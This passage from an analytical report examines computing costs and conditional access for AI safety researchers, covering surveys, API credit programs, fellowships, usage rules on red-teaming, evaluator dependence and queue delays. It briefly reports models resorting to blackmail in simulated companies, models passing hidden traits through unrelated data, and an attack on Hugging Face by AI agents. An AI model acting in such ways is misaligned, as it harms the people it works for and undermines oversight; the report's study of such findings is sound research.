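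The $5,000 study is also less precise. If its tasks are a random eighth of the original set, the margin of error in a model's score is about 2.8 times as wide, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The cash share leaves out this loss of precision. The full-study share in the first column includes it, but exaggerates the burden if the smaller study would have answered the question well enough. The real burden on the middle researcher lies somewhere between the two figures, 10% and 80%, so reporting both gives the range.

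### When a low share hides hardship

A simple budget share doesn't distinguish people who can't afford any computing power from theorists who don't need it, because both spend nothing on it. This can make the average misleading. Suppose ten independent researchers have grants of $26,000 each and all want to run a study that needs $13,000 of computing power. One spends half the grant on it and the other nine give up, so the average budget share is 5%. If the price then halves and four of the nine decide they can afford the study, five people each spend 25% of their grants. The average rises to 12.5%, even though computing power is cheaper and more people can do their research.

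Surveys of people who have published papers or won grants have the same weakness. Allen and Taufer report that in fiscal year 2025 the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%. If the money for new grants also held steady, the average new grant grew by 25%. A $40,000 evaluation that took 20% of a $200,000 grant would take 16% of a $250,000 one. A survey of grant holders would show a lighter burden, even though the evaluation costs the same and fewer people have grants.

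Spending as a share of income or budget also leaves out free computing power. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of a system that answers scientists' questions from their own documents, used one H100 that the group obtained through the ACCESS program. The group paid nothing for it directly, but the paper describes the allocation as "a real, finite compute resource rather than a cost-free one". Analysts who include such use must choose a price for it. The paper gives prices of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist GPU companies and $6.98 an hour for a single H100 from Microsoft, so a month of continuous use would be worth between $1,440 and about $5,000. A survey should record the hours so that analysts can apply whichever price suits their question.

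### When a high share is a choice

Spending a large share of a budget on computing power doesn't necessarily mean hardship. Harvard's Kempner Institute is well funded, and computing takes about 30% of the $500 million gift behind it. A well-funded safety lab might spend half its budget on training models because that is its main work. Economists find a similar pattern in households, where poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food and richer ones spend a larger share on travel. A high share is more likely to mean hardship when the buyer has little choice about how much to buy.

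The burden of spending a given share of a budget on computing depends partly on how much money is left. A lab that spends half of a $10 million budget on computing can still pay a substantial staff. An independent researcher who spends half of a $26,000 grant has $13,000 to live on. How they would spend extra money is also informative. A lab that would use another $100,000 to hire people is probably not short of computing power, whatever share of its budget goes to computing.

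Having few GPUs doesn't prove hardship either. In a 2021 survey described below, researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, but they reported the least trouble running their experiments. They may have chosen projects to suit their equipment, or their projects may not have needed much computing power.

### What surveys have measured

No published survey appears to have measured spending on computing power as a share of safety researchers' incomes or budgets. Several surveys of researchers in neighboring fields give part of the picture:

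| Survey | When | Replies | Closest question to a budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | July 2021 | 312 | Number of GPUs available |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | April 2024 | 50 | Monthly cloud budget |
| Hao and colleagues | September to December 2024 | 229 | Cost of API use for one paper |
| Williams and colleagues | Published 2025 | 57 | Yearly spending on models and hardware |

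The oldest survey covers researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, asked how many GPUs each person could use, and 62% of respondents had fewer than eight. Fifteen respondents, or 6.6%, had access to about 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs. The average was almost 50 GPUs per person, so an average share or budget would describe almost nobody in this group.

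Lee and colleagues also asked whether a lack of computing resources had prevented respondents from running experiments important to one of their projects in the previous year. About 57% said yes and 36% said no. Students had the most trouble reproducing earlier results. The survey also found that 30% had received reviews asking for experiments that were too expensive for them. This matters for any measure of required spending, because a reviewer can raise the cost of an adequate study after the researcher has used up the budget.

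These results are dated, because the survey took place before ChatGPT, when a language researcher could do respectable work by fine-tuning a small model on one GPU. Lee and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, received no replies from Africa and warn that the sample is not representative. Respondents could leave the question about GPUs blank if they couldn't estimate the number, and more than a quarter left it blank.

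Khandelwal and colleagues ran the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite. They spent three weeks recruiting academics through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels, and received 50 replies from 35 institutions. About 60% of the respondents were doctoral students. When asked for their monthly cloud budget in dollars, 85% of all respondents answered zero.

That zero may come from a researcher with a good campus cluster who has no need for a cloud budget. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academics mostly use machines their institutions own because it is cheaper. At the time, a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But the budget share could also be zero for the professor at an American liberal arts college who said the institution had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

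Two-thirds of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower, where 1 meant being unable to run most of the experiments they wanted and 3 meant being able to run "many but not all". That group therefore includes people with severe shortages and people with fairly ordinary limits. With only 50 replies, the 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if respondents had been selected at random, and people who are annoyed about their GPUs may be more likely to answer a survey about them.

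Hao and colleagues, whose study of conference papers appeared earlier, also surveyed 229 first authors in late 2024. They asked about the number of GPUs, the cost of API use and the type of funding, but not the size of the grant. They accepted only replies about finished, publicly available papers, which made the answers easier to check but left out projects that ended when funding ran out. A final question invited authors to mention other costs, such as money wasted on runs with the wrong settings.

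The best information on actual spending comes from software-engineering researchers. Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, sent a questionnaire to the researchers behind 177 papers that tested language models and received 57 replies. Respondents had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the previous 12 months. Those who bought hardware to run open models had spent $3,000 to $40,000 on it. Many mentioned electricity, but none could estimate its cost, because their institutions paid the bill or it was hard to measure.

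The top of the range would use up an entire $50,000 grant, or 1% of the budget of a department that spends $5 million a year. Williams and colleagues did not report incomes or grants alongside the spending, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. When asked whether they could keep paying for commercial models, 56% of researchers didn't know and 9% said they could not. For open models, 38% were uncertain, and only one person expected to be unable to afford the hardware. About 36% of the answers on how they would pay for commercial models mentioned research grants, 26% institutional support, 24% free credits or collaboration with companies, and 12% the researchers' own money.

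More recent evidence on personal spending comes from mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asked 181 researchers who used AI subscriptions how they paid for them, allowing more than one answer. About 62% paid out of pocket, 23% had access through a department or university, 20% through an adviser or research group, and 12% received it free from an AI company. A $200 monthly subscription would take 6% of a $40,000 stipend, which is below the 10% threshold for catastrophic health spending but still noticeable for a student. Grant accounts would not include this personal spending. Mathematicians use these subscriptions as research assistants, so the survey measures how often researchers pay for AI tools themselves, not what safety experiments cost.

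These surveys show that some researchers pay for computing power themselves, that access is very uneven, and that many researchers had experiments they could not run, but they do not establish whether the burden on safety researchers is regressive. The safety field also has a large and growing supply of philanthropic money, which could make its researchers better off than the average academic.

### Comparing costs with national income

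International comparisons measure the price of computing against income per person more often than surveys of researchers do. *Bridging the new digital divide*, an undated blog post by GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of yearly economic output (GDP) per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. The post doesn't name the GPU, but Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, which implies a price of about $1,500. That is close to the $1,300 that Khandelwal and colleagues gave for a second-hand gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A data-center H100 at $30,000 would cost about 15 times Kenya's GDP per person.

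Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025) similarly reports that Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, might be paying up to $40,000 per data-center GPU, almost 20 times the continent's average yearly household income. The ratio shows the difference in wealth, but households don't buy these chips, so the relevant comparison for Cassava is with its own revenue or investment budget.

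Rental prices may also be higher in Africa. In May 2026, an hour on an H100 cost about $13.55 there, against a global average of $7.32, according to data from the price tracker Signwl reported by allAfrica. Signwl's chief executive attributed the gap to limited supply and high energy costs. Signwl's global average is far above the $2.74 and $3.53 in October's indexes, probably because Signwl gives more weight to expensive providers, so its comparison between regions is more useful than its price levels.

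If Signwl's figures are right, a month on one H100 would cost about $9,760 in Africa and $5,270 at the global average. The African price is nearly five times annual GDP per person in Kenya, while the global average is about 6% of annual GDP per person in the United States (roughly $85,000). Most of that difference comes from income, because the African price is less than twice the global average but GDP per person is more than 40 times higher in the United States than in Kenya. A researcher in Nairobi can often avoid the local price by renting a machine in another country. However, GSMA notes that foreign-exchange restrictions limit access to cloud services in countries such as Ethiopia, and that the fall of Nigeria's currency made computing more expensive there.

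Tokens also take a larger share of income in poorer countries, because companies generally sell them for the same dollar price everywhere. The earlier example of 50 long tasks run eight times with GPT-5.5 cost $1,550, which is about 2% of GDP per person in the United States and 78% in Kenya. These comparisons should use market exchange rates. Economists often adjust incomes for lower local prices when they compare living standards, but cheaper food and rent in Nairobi don't reduce the dollar price a Kenyan researcher pays an American company.

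Data on African AI developers also illustrate the priced-out problem. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, analyzed a group of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs at their workplace and 4% paid for cloud GPUs, usually with credits or investors' money. Most of that 4% could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits each person's computing. Average spending per person in this group would be tiny, and it would be almost no guide to how much computing people needed.

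Tsado and Lee wrote that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an old A100, which works out to almost $17 an hour. That is far too much for a single chip, so it may be the price of a machine with several. At October 2026's median advertised rate for the newer H100, $1,000 would buy about nine hours a day. Both founders promote shared computing for Africa, so they have an interest in showing a large gap, but unusual pricing does not easily explain the 95% figure. That figure also covers data scientists in general, many of whom may not need a GPU every day.

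National income is a poor substitute for a researcher's actual budget. Hao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a country's GDP per person and its number of funded papers on large general-purpose models, and concluded that institutional support and policy mattered more. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, 30.4% of papers involving China were in the top fifth of their year by reported GPU capacity, the highest share of any country, although China's income per person is much lower than that of the United States or Japan. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, a respondent from Oman said GPUs were difficult to find in the Middle East, while another mentioned a Swiss program that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s. A better international measure would divide the price of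 a standard package of computing by a typical research grant or academic salary in each country.

### What a survey of safety researchers should ask

Allen and Taufer propose surveys, interviews and workshops to find out who bears the costs of computing research. Safety research is a small enough field to survey fairly thoroughly, and the questions can be short:

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
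| What did you or your lab spend on GPU rental, hardware, APIs and subscriptions in the past 12 months? | Gives the cash numerator |
| Who paid each bill? | Identifies whose income or budget to use |
| How many free GPU-hours and how much donated credit did you use? | Reveals use that cost no cash |
| What were your income, your grant and its length, and your lab's total and unrestricted budgets? | Allows several denominators |
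| What would your main planned study have cost at a standard you would publish? | Measures required spending |
| Did you shrink, delay or drop a study, and what was the main reason? | Finds people who were priced out |
| What would you do with another $10,000 that had no conditions? | Separates shortage from choice |

A survey question about why researchers dropped studies should list staff time, access to models and a lack of good ideas as possible reasons alongside computing power, because people are more likely to blame computing if it is the only reason mentioned. Respondents should take spending figures from their billing records, because people's memories of computing use are unreliable.

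A list of published authors or current grant holders would leave out the people most likely to have been priced out. The survey should also reach rejected applicants, recent graduates of training programs and people who have left the field. It should include theorists and ask why they chose theory, because some may have switched when they could no longer afford experiments. Funders could help by sending the questionnaire to everyone who applied in the past two years.

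If the earlier estimate of about 600 full-time technical safety researchers is roughly right, around 510 work outside the four largest AI companies. A random sample of about 220 would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points for the whole group. Comparing independent researchers with small labs and universities would need replies from most people in each category. That would be difficult, but Williams and colleagues got 57 replies to a ten-question form, and a funder could include a short questionnaire in its grant reports.

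In such a small field, an exact grant size and a job title can identify a respondent. Respondents could choose from income and budget ranges, and the organizers could publish results only for groups above a minimum size. Ranges make each share less exact but still distinguish a 2% share from a 20% share. The survey would also need repeating at least once a year, since H100 rental prices rose by about half between January and August 2026.

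## Access that comes with conditions

Many safety researchers use computing power that companies, charities and governments give them for free. In return, these donors decide how the researchers can use it and sometimes what they can publish.

### How to put a price on a condition

Economists call selling several products as a package bundling. In pure bundling customers can buy the products only together, while mixed bundling also lets them buy each one separately. Tying is a related practice in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another, as when a printer company requires its customers to buy its ink. Microsoft's reported minimum order of 1,000 GPUs works like a bundle because customers can't rent fewer.

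A free offer carries a price if the researcher would pay to have the same access without the condition:

price of a condition = value of the access without the condition − value of the access with it

Suppose a researcher wants to run one test on models from three companies, at $400 per company. One company donates $1,000 in credits that work only on its own models, so the researcher can use just $400 of them. Credits that worked everywhere would have covered $1,000 of the $1,200 bill, so the restriction costs the researcher $600. A researcher who studies only the donor's models would lose nothing from the restriction.

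Conditions can also benefit the researcher. A student who has never run an experiment may prefer a fellowship with an assigned mentor to the same money without one.

### Credits for one company's models

Anthropic and OpenAI both give safety researchers free credits for their own APIs. The terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) resemble those that OpenAI publishes for its Researcher Access Program:

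| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual award | $1,000 | Up to $1,000 |
| What the credits buy | Anthropic's standard models | OpenAI's publicly available models |
| Who can apply | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Researchers with an institution, and nonprofits that do research |
| Review of applications | Monthly | Every three months |
| Exemption from the usage rules | No | No |

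At the GPT-5.5 prices used earlier, $1,000 buys about 258 attempts at a 100-step task. That is enough to try 50 tasks five times each, but not eight, and slightly too few for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1% of attempts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost 40 times as much. Credits of $1,000 suit a pilot study or a project built on short questions.

Researchers cannot use the credits to pay for a rival's model as the grader, or for a GPU to run an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also prohibit selling the credits, giving them away or exchanging them for cash, and unused credits expire after a year. A researcher who changes universities cannot take the credits along and has to apply again, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

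OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but it requires an active affiliation with a university or other research organization. Independent researchers, who may have the fewest resources, need to find an institution first. Anthropic does not list that requirement, but it receives thousands of applications a month and does not reply to the ones it turns down.

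OpenAI has also started to offer academics free use of ChatGPT, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. That may save a scientist the cost of a subscription, but a chat application is a poor tool for running thousands of test questions, the kind of work API credits are meant for.

### Fellowships with a mentor's agenda

Fellowships offer far more computing power than credit programs, along with a salary and supervision. Anthropic's four-month fellows program provides about $15,000 a month for computing power, and it paid fellows in the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week. Over four months, that comes to about $60,000 for computing power and $65,000 for the fellow, which together are almost five times Manifund's average grant. At Nebius's October price, $60,000 would rent eight H100s for 69 days.

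The fellowship limits the choice of topic. Fellows choose from project ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch to fit the company's research priorities, then shape the project with their mentor. Unlike the credits, the computing money isn't limited to Anthropic's products, and fellows mostly use open-weight models and public APIs. Suppose a researcher would be equally happy with the fellowship, worth about $125,000, and with a $90,000 grant to pursue their own idea. The fellowship's conditions, including the mentor's agenda, then lower its value to this researcher by about $35,000, even after counting the benefit of the mentoring.

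OpenAI started a similar program in September 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentors from the company, but no access to its internal systems, and they must produce a substantial piece of research by February 2027. The announcement gave no amounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its internal safety teams. A company can hardly set up a five-month program with outside partners in a few hours, so the timing is weak evidence of a public relations motive.

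Researchers can also join a fellowship run by a nonprofit instead of an AI company. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a ten-week program from MATS Research with a $5,000 monthly stipend, $8,000 a month for computing power, and free housing and meals. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent organizations such as Redwood Research. MATS fellows have a wider choice of mentors and agendas than Anthropic fellows. But they get less than a third as much computing power, roughly $18,000 in total, partly because the program is shorter.

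### Access without the weights

Donated credits buy only API access, so the company keeps the weights. Anthropic's program also excludes fine-tuning and unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a small number of partners who test them before launch. The company also lets some researchers use certain retired models at the normal price.

OpenAI lists interpretability among the subjects it wants to support, including how models work internally and whether researchers can extract knowledge a model has but doesn't state. API credits are a poor match for much of that work. Researchers can learn a good deal by comparing a model's answers to many versions of a question, but most interpretability methods need the model's weights. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, but the credits don't cover the GPUs to run them.

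This condition can make the credits nearly worthless to an interpretability researcher, but it barely reduces their value to someone who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice.

### Usage rules that forbid some safety tests

A tester has to send a model dangerous requests to find out whether it refuses them, so the company's monitoring software may not be able to tell a tester from a criminal. Researchers call this work red-teaming, and it often includes jailbreaking, or finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

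Recipients of Anthropic's credits must follow the same usage policy as everyone else, and the company acts against any organization whose prompts break the rules too often. An organization that does mostly red-teaming will almost inevitably have a high rate of violations. Anthropic also advises research programs to set up one account for all their members, so one person's jailbreaking study could interrupt a colleague's harmless one. A program with both kinds of work would be wise to ask Anthropic whether it can keep them separate.

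Anthropic offers two other routes. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption, which favors people with connections at the company. Jailbreaking specialists can apply to a program that pays for reported weaknesses, but it may not suit a study that compares several companies' safeguards.

Researchers who use OpenAI's models are in a similar position. The company tells users who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal, and its credit terms let it cancel an account's remaining credits when it cancels the account. A researcher with $800 in credits left could lose them along with a half-finished experiment, and might then avoid the tests most likely to trigger a suspension.

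Companies have good reasons for these rules. They can't easily tell a safety researcher from someone falsely claiming to be one, and checking thousands of applicants a month would cost far more than the credits. Exempting anyone who asked would invite misuse.

### Early access and review before publication

Evaluators who want to test a model before its release have to accept further terms. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to try unreleased models, including o3-mini. The *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed researchers to use the models only for safety research, and let OpenAI read prompts and outputs to enforce the terms and end access without notice. They also banned using the model's outputs to train another model, which ruled out some ways of building a model organism. The terms did not require review before publication, although OpenAI's general business terms also applied.

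In 2025 METR agreed to let OpenAI review its report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had taken out: details of a checklist of assurances it had sought from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Readers have to trust METR that the cuts did not affect its conclusions, because they would need the missing reasoning to check those conclusions themselves.

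METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which examined how OpenAI had tested its open-weight models for danger, went through a similar review. In it, METR still complained that OpenAI had not shared the thresholds at which it would classify a model as high-risk, or the reasoning behind them. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for that classification, as only partly addressed.

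The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could leave unannounced at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. If six companies joined and two left after seeing unflattering drafts, the published report would cover four, and readers would have no way to know that the other two had been involved.

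Evaluators also limit what their own staff can see. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization. They cover matters including non-public model access and relationships with AI companies. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they can also leave fewer colleagues able to check a result.

### Conditions on public money

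Government grants also come with conditions. The largest recent example for safety research is the Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications and chose 60, with total funding of £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also funders.

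UK AISI said at the time that it would take new applications in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* has since listed applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs. UK AISI's *Grants* also describes a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project and, in some cases, computing power.

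Alignment Project grants could combine cash, cloud credits and expert advice. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, recipients of the government's own money could not negotiate the agreement, and each funder could score applications by its own criteria. Corporate funders therefore had some influence over which projects got money, though expert reviewers and a moderation board also assessed the full proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that publication limits would depend on the funder and the project. Independent researchers would usually be paired with an organization to manage the grant, and for-profit companies might have to give up equity in return for investment.

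The standard agreement from DSIT, the government department that contains UK AISI, lets researchers keep the rights to their work but gives the government a permanent license to use, publish and sell it. The department can also stop payments or demand the money back if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". The phrase is broad enough that a cautious researcher might hesitate to criticize the government's AI policy.

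For a small lab, the payment schedule may matter more. The department normally pays only after the recipient has paid its bills. A lab that starts renting eight H100s in January can claim for that month by mid-February and receive the money by about mid-March. By then it will have paid for two and a half months, or about $65,000 at Nebius's October price. A lab with no reserves could struggle to accept the grant unless it has donated cloud credits or receives the one advance payment that UK AISI said it might make in exceptional cases.

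### Whether dependence weakens criticism

Axios interviewed evaluators in the summer of 2026 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He traced short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks to the same cause.

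His remark suggests a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators need things that only the company can provide, such as a model that it has not released.
2. The company can take these things away at little cost to itself.
3. Harsh findings hurt the company, so it might take them away in response.
4. Evaluators know this and want to keep their access.
5. Evaluators will therefore sometimes soften a finding, leave it out or choose a safer subject.

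There is good evidence that evaluators need AI companies' cooperation and that companies can end it. OpenAI's early-access terms allowed it to end access without notice, and companies could quietly withdraw from METR's 2026 report. Evaluators depend less on companies for open-weight models, which anyone can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement", while METR did most of its other evaluations in partnership with a developer. Evaluators' dependence on companies may grow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing just before release comes too late. Evaluators who tested earlier would need unreleased models, which only the developer can supply.

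The weakest step in the argument is the claim that companies would retaliate. There is no well-known case of a company cutting off an evaluator because of a critical report, and doing so openly would damage its reputation. But a company could retaliate quietly by letting an arrangement lapse or inviting someone else next time. We would also expect to see no known cases if evaluators were careful never to provoke retaliation.

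If companies prefer to work with friendly evaluators, the group that tests unreleased models will become friendlier over time, even if every member reports exactly what they found. Hiring could have a similar effect. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time. If that share held for all of the 200-plus fellows so far, about 70 would have joined, more than a tenth of the estimated 600 people in technical safety work. Fellows who hope for a job have some reason not to annoy their mentors. But people who already admire Anthropic are also more likely to apply for the fellowship, so the hiring rate does not show whether hoping for a job affects what fellows publish.

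Nobody appears to have measured whether dependence changes what evaluators write. A study could compare the criticism in evaluators' reports on their partners' models with the criticism in reports on the same models by evaluators who had only public access. Comparing METR's partnership reports with its work on DeepSeek and Qwen wouldn't settle the question, because the models differ.

METR tries to limit its dependence on AI companies by refusing their money and donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens, and METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. If a company cut METR off, METR could still pay its staff, but it would have more trouble continuing to test that company's models. It could buy tokens for released models, though it couldn't buy early access to new ones.

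### What researchers get in return

Critics of bundles can underestimate the help that comes with the computing power. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers, and it says that people from physics and cybersecurity have done well. With a grant of the same size, fellows without that background would have to find their own mentors. Anthropic reports that more than 65% of fellows have published work from the program. That figure doesn't show how many would have published anyway, but for beginners the mentoring may be worth more than the freedom they give up. The Alignment Project also gave all 101 shortlisted applicants, including the 41 or so who received no grant, four weeks with a research sponsor to improve their proposals.

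Recipients also publish findings that embarrass their sponsors. Anthropic's fellows helped test 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own, in simulated companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail. Other fellows showed that a model can pass hidden traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. Both findings are serious criticisms of the technology, but neither criticizes Anthropic's management. Because Anthropic chose these examples, they can't show whether a fellow could publish such criticism.

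METR's record is better evidence because it includes criticism of what companies do. In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts. It investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and in September its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate. In October it published a review of part of another Anthropic risk report. An evaluator that only wanted to please its partners would be unlikely to do all this, though we can't tell from this record whether METR would have been harsher with guaranteed access.

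A third defense of bundles is that cash might buy less. Credits usually cost a company less than their face value. If $10,000 in credits costs a company $3,000 to provide, it could give $3,000 in cash for the same money. The researcher in the earlier example, who valued those credits at about $4,000, would be better off with the credits. If they cost the company $6,000 to provide, the researcher would be better off with $6,000 in cash. During a shortage, the cost of providing credits comes close to their face value, so the case for cash is strongest when computing power is scarce. No company publishes this cost, and cash can't buy early access in any case.

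### Legal protection for good-faith testing

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a legal and technical "safe harbor" for independent testing. A company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems, and not to close their accounts for such work. Because a company may be a poor judge of its own critics, the group suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers instead, and that companies should offer a transparent appeals process.

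The technical part addresses the problem that credit holders face, which existing legal protections mostly leave unsolved. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test generative AI, partly because it thought the obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms rather than copyright law.

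Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing the most powerful models or publishing the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Companies can also choose these evaluators by their own published criteria, so a researcher with $1,000 in credits doesn't necessarily qualify.

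Any safe harbor needs a way to decide who is acting in good faith. If universities do the vetting, independent researchers may again need an institution to vouch for them. A loose test would help criminals, but a strict one could take as long as asking the company for an exemption.

A safe harbor also protects only people who already have access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had worked with companies through informal pilots and compute credits, and called for formal arrangements that would commit companies to giving evaluators access. Without such a commitment, a company could fully honor a safe harbor and still decline to renew a critic's credits, and the critic would find it very hard to prove why.

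## Waiting as a cost

A formula can combine the money paid for a result with the costs of waiting and lateness:

full cost = money paid + (hours lost × value of an hour) + loss from a late result

Waiting for computing power can waste working hours that a researcher could have put to better use. A job that sits in a queue overnight usually wastes none, but one that blocks the next step of a study can waste several days. The harm from a delay also depends on when someone needs the result. A thesis chapter may lose nothing by arriving a month late, but a safety test loses much of its value if the company has already released the model.

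Suppose a researcher has a ten-hour job for eight H100s. Renting them at Nebius's October price of $4.50 per GPU-hour would cost $360. The campus cluster is free, but the job would wait two days in the queue, and the researcher would lose about four working hours. For a doctoral student on $40,000 a year, or about $20 an hour, those hours are worth $80, so waiting is much cheaper than renting. For a staff researcher at $150 an hour, they are worth $600, so renting is cheaper. If the student has a conference deadline the next day, the loss from a late result outweighs the other costs, and renting is the better choice if someone will pay the $360.

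When a facility charges nothing for GPU time, researchers ask for more than it has, and the queue grows until the wait deters some of them, as a price would. A cloud company can spend its customers' payments on more machines, but the hours researchers lose in a queue benefit nobody.

Waiting is hardest on researchers with little time left. A funder can add money to a grant, but a ten-week fellowship still ends after ten weeks. Each two-day wait that stops work takes about 3% of the fellowship, but hardly any of a permanent professor's time.

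### Seventy days for the same money

An experiment that needs 1,920 GPU-hours takes 80 days on one GPU, or 10 days on eight if the work divides perfectly among them. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the rental costs $8,640 either way, but the group with one GPU waits 70 days longer.

A group that rents by the hour and has the cash would use eight GPUs. The 70-day wait affects groups that own a single machine, have a quota of one GPU, or have a funder that pays in installments too small to cover $864 a day.

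Researchers can do other work during those 70 days, but they still have to check on the run. If that takes half an hour a day, the slower run adds 35 working hours, worth $700 for the student or $5,250 for the staff researcher. The delay does more harm when each experiment depends on the one before. Three such runs in a row take 30 days on eight GPUs and 240 days on one.

### Training times on academic machines in 2024

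Besides surveying academics' budgets, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long models would take to train on the hardware academics had in 2024. For each combination of model and machine, they found the largest batch of data that fit in the GPUs' memory, timed a few training steps, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the model's original training. They repeated this with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques and kept the fastest result. The tests covered nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

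The table gives their estimates, in days, for Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Weights | Two RTX 3090s | One A100 | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 69 | 50 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 109 | 72 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,040 | 342 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 7,157 | Not possible | 170 | 77 | 32 |

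For a model with 1 billion weights, training speed rises in proportion to the number of A100s. Larger models gain even more from extra GPUs, probably because a single GPU runs short of memory and has to use slower methods. Training the model with 2.8 billion weights takes 166 days on one H100 and 15 days on eight. At $4.50 an hour per GPU, the single GPU would cost about $17,900 and the eight about $13,000, so the group with one GPU would pay more and wait five months longer.

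The title of the study, *$100K or 100 Days*, comes from a comparison for the model with 1 billion weights. A machine with four H100s cost $130,000 and could train the model in 8 days, while one with two RTX 3090s cost $4,000 and needed 108 days. If the machines were used for only one run, each day saved would cost $1,260. Over five years of constant use, however, the H100s could train the model about 228 times at roughly $570 per run, and the RTX 3090s about 17 times at roughly $240 per run. The cheaper machine costs less per model but trains about a thirteenth as many.

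These estimates assume that researchers know how to tune their software. With default settings, training the same model on four A100s would have taken 41 days instead of 18. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that estimates based only on hardware specifications were too optimistic by a factor of six, so a student who planned for one week could need six. They extrapolated training times from short tests with random data, and a full run would take somewhat longer. The H100 figures are still useful to anyone who rents those chips in 2026.

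### Applications, purchases and waiting lists

Researchers who want to use a national facility usually have to apply first. The NAIRR pilot accepts three-page proposals at any time, and reviewers assess them about once a month. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Many applicants may wait less than the maximum of about 16 weeks, but a wait that long would use up almost all of Anthropic's four-month fellowship or about 30% of a one-year grant. The timetable may change under the NSF's new operations center for NAIRR.

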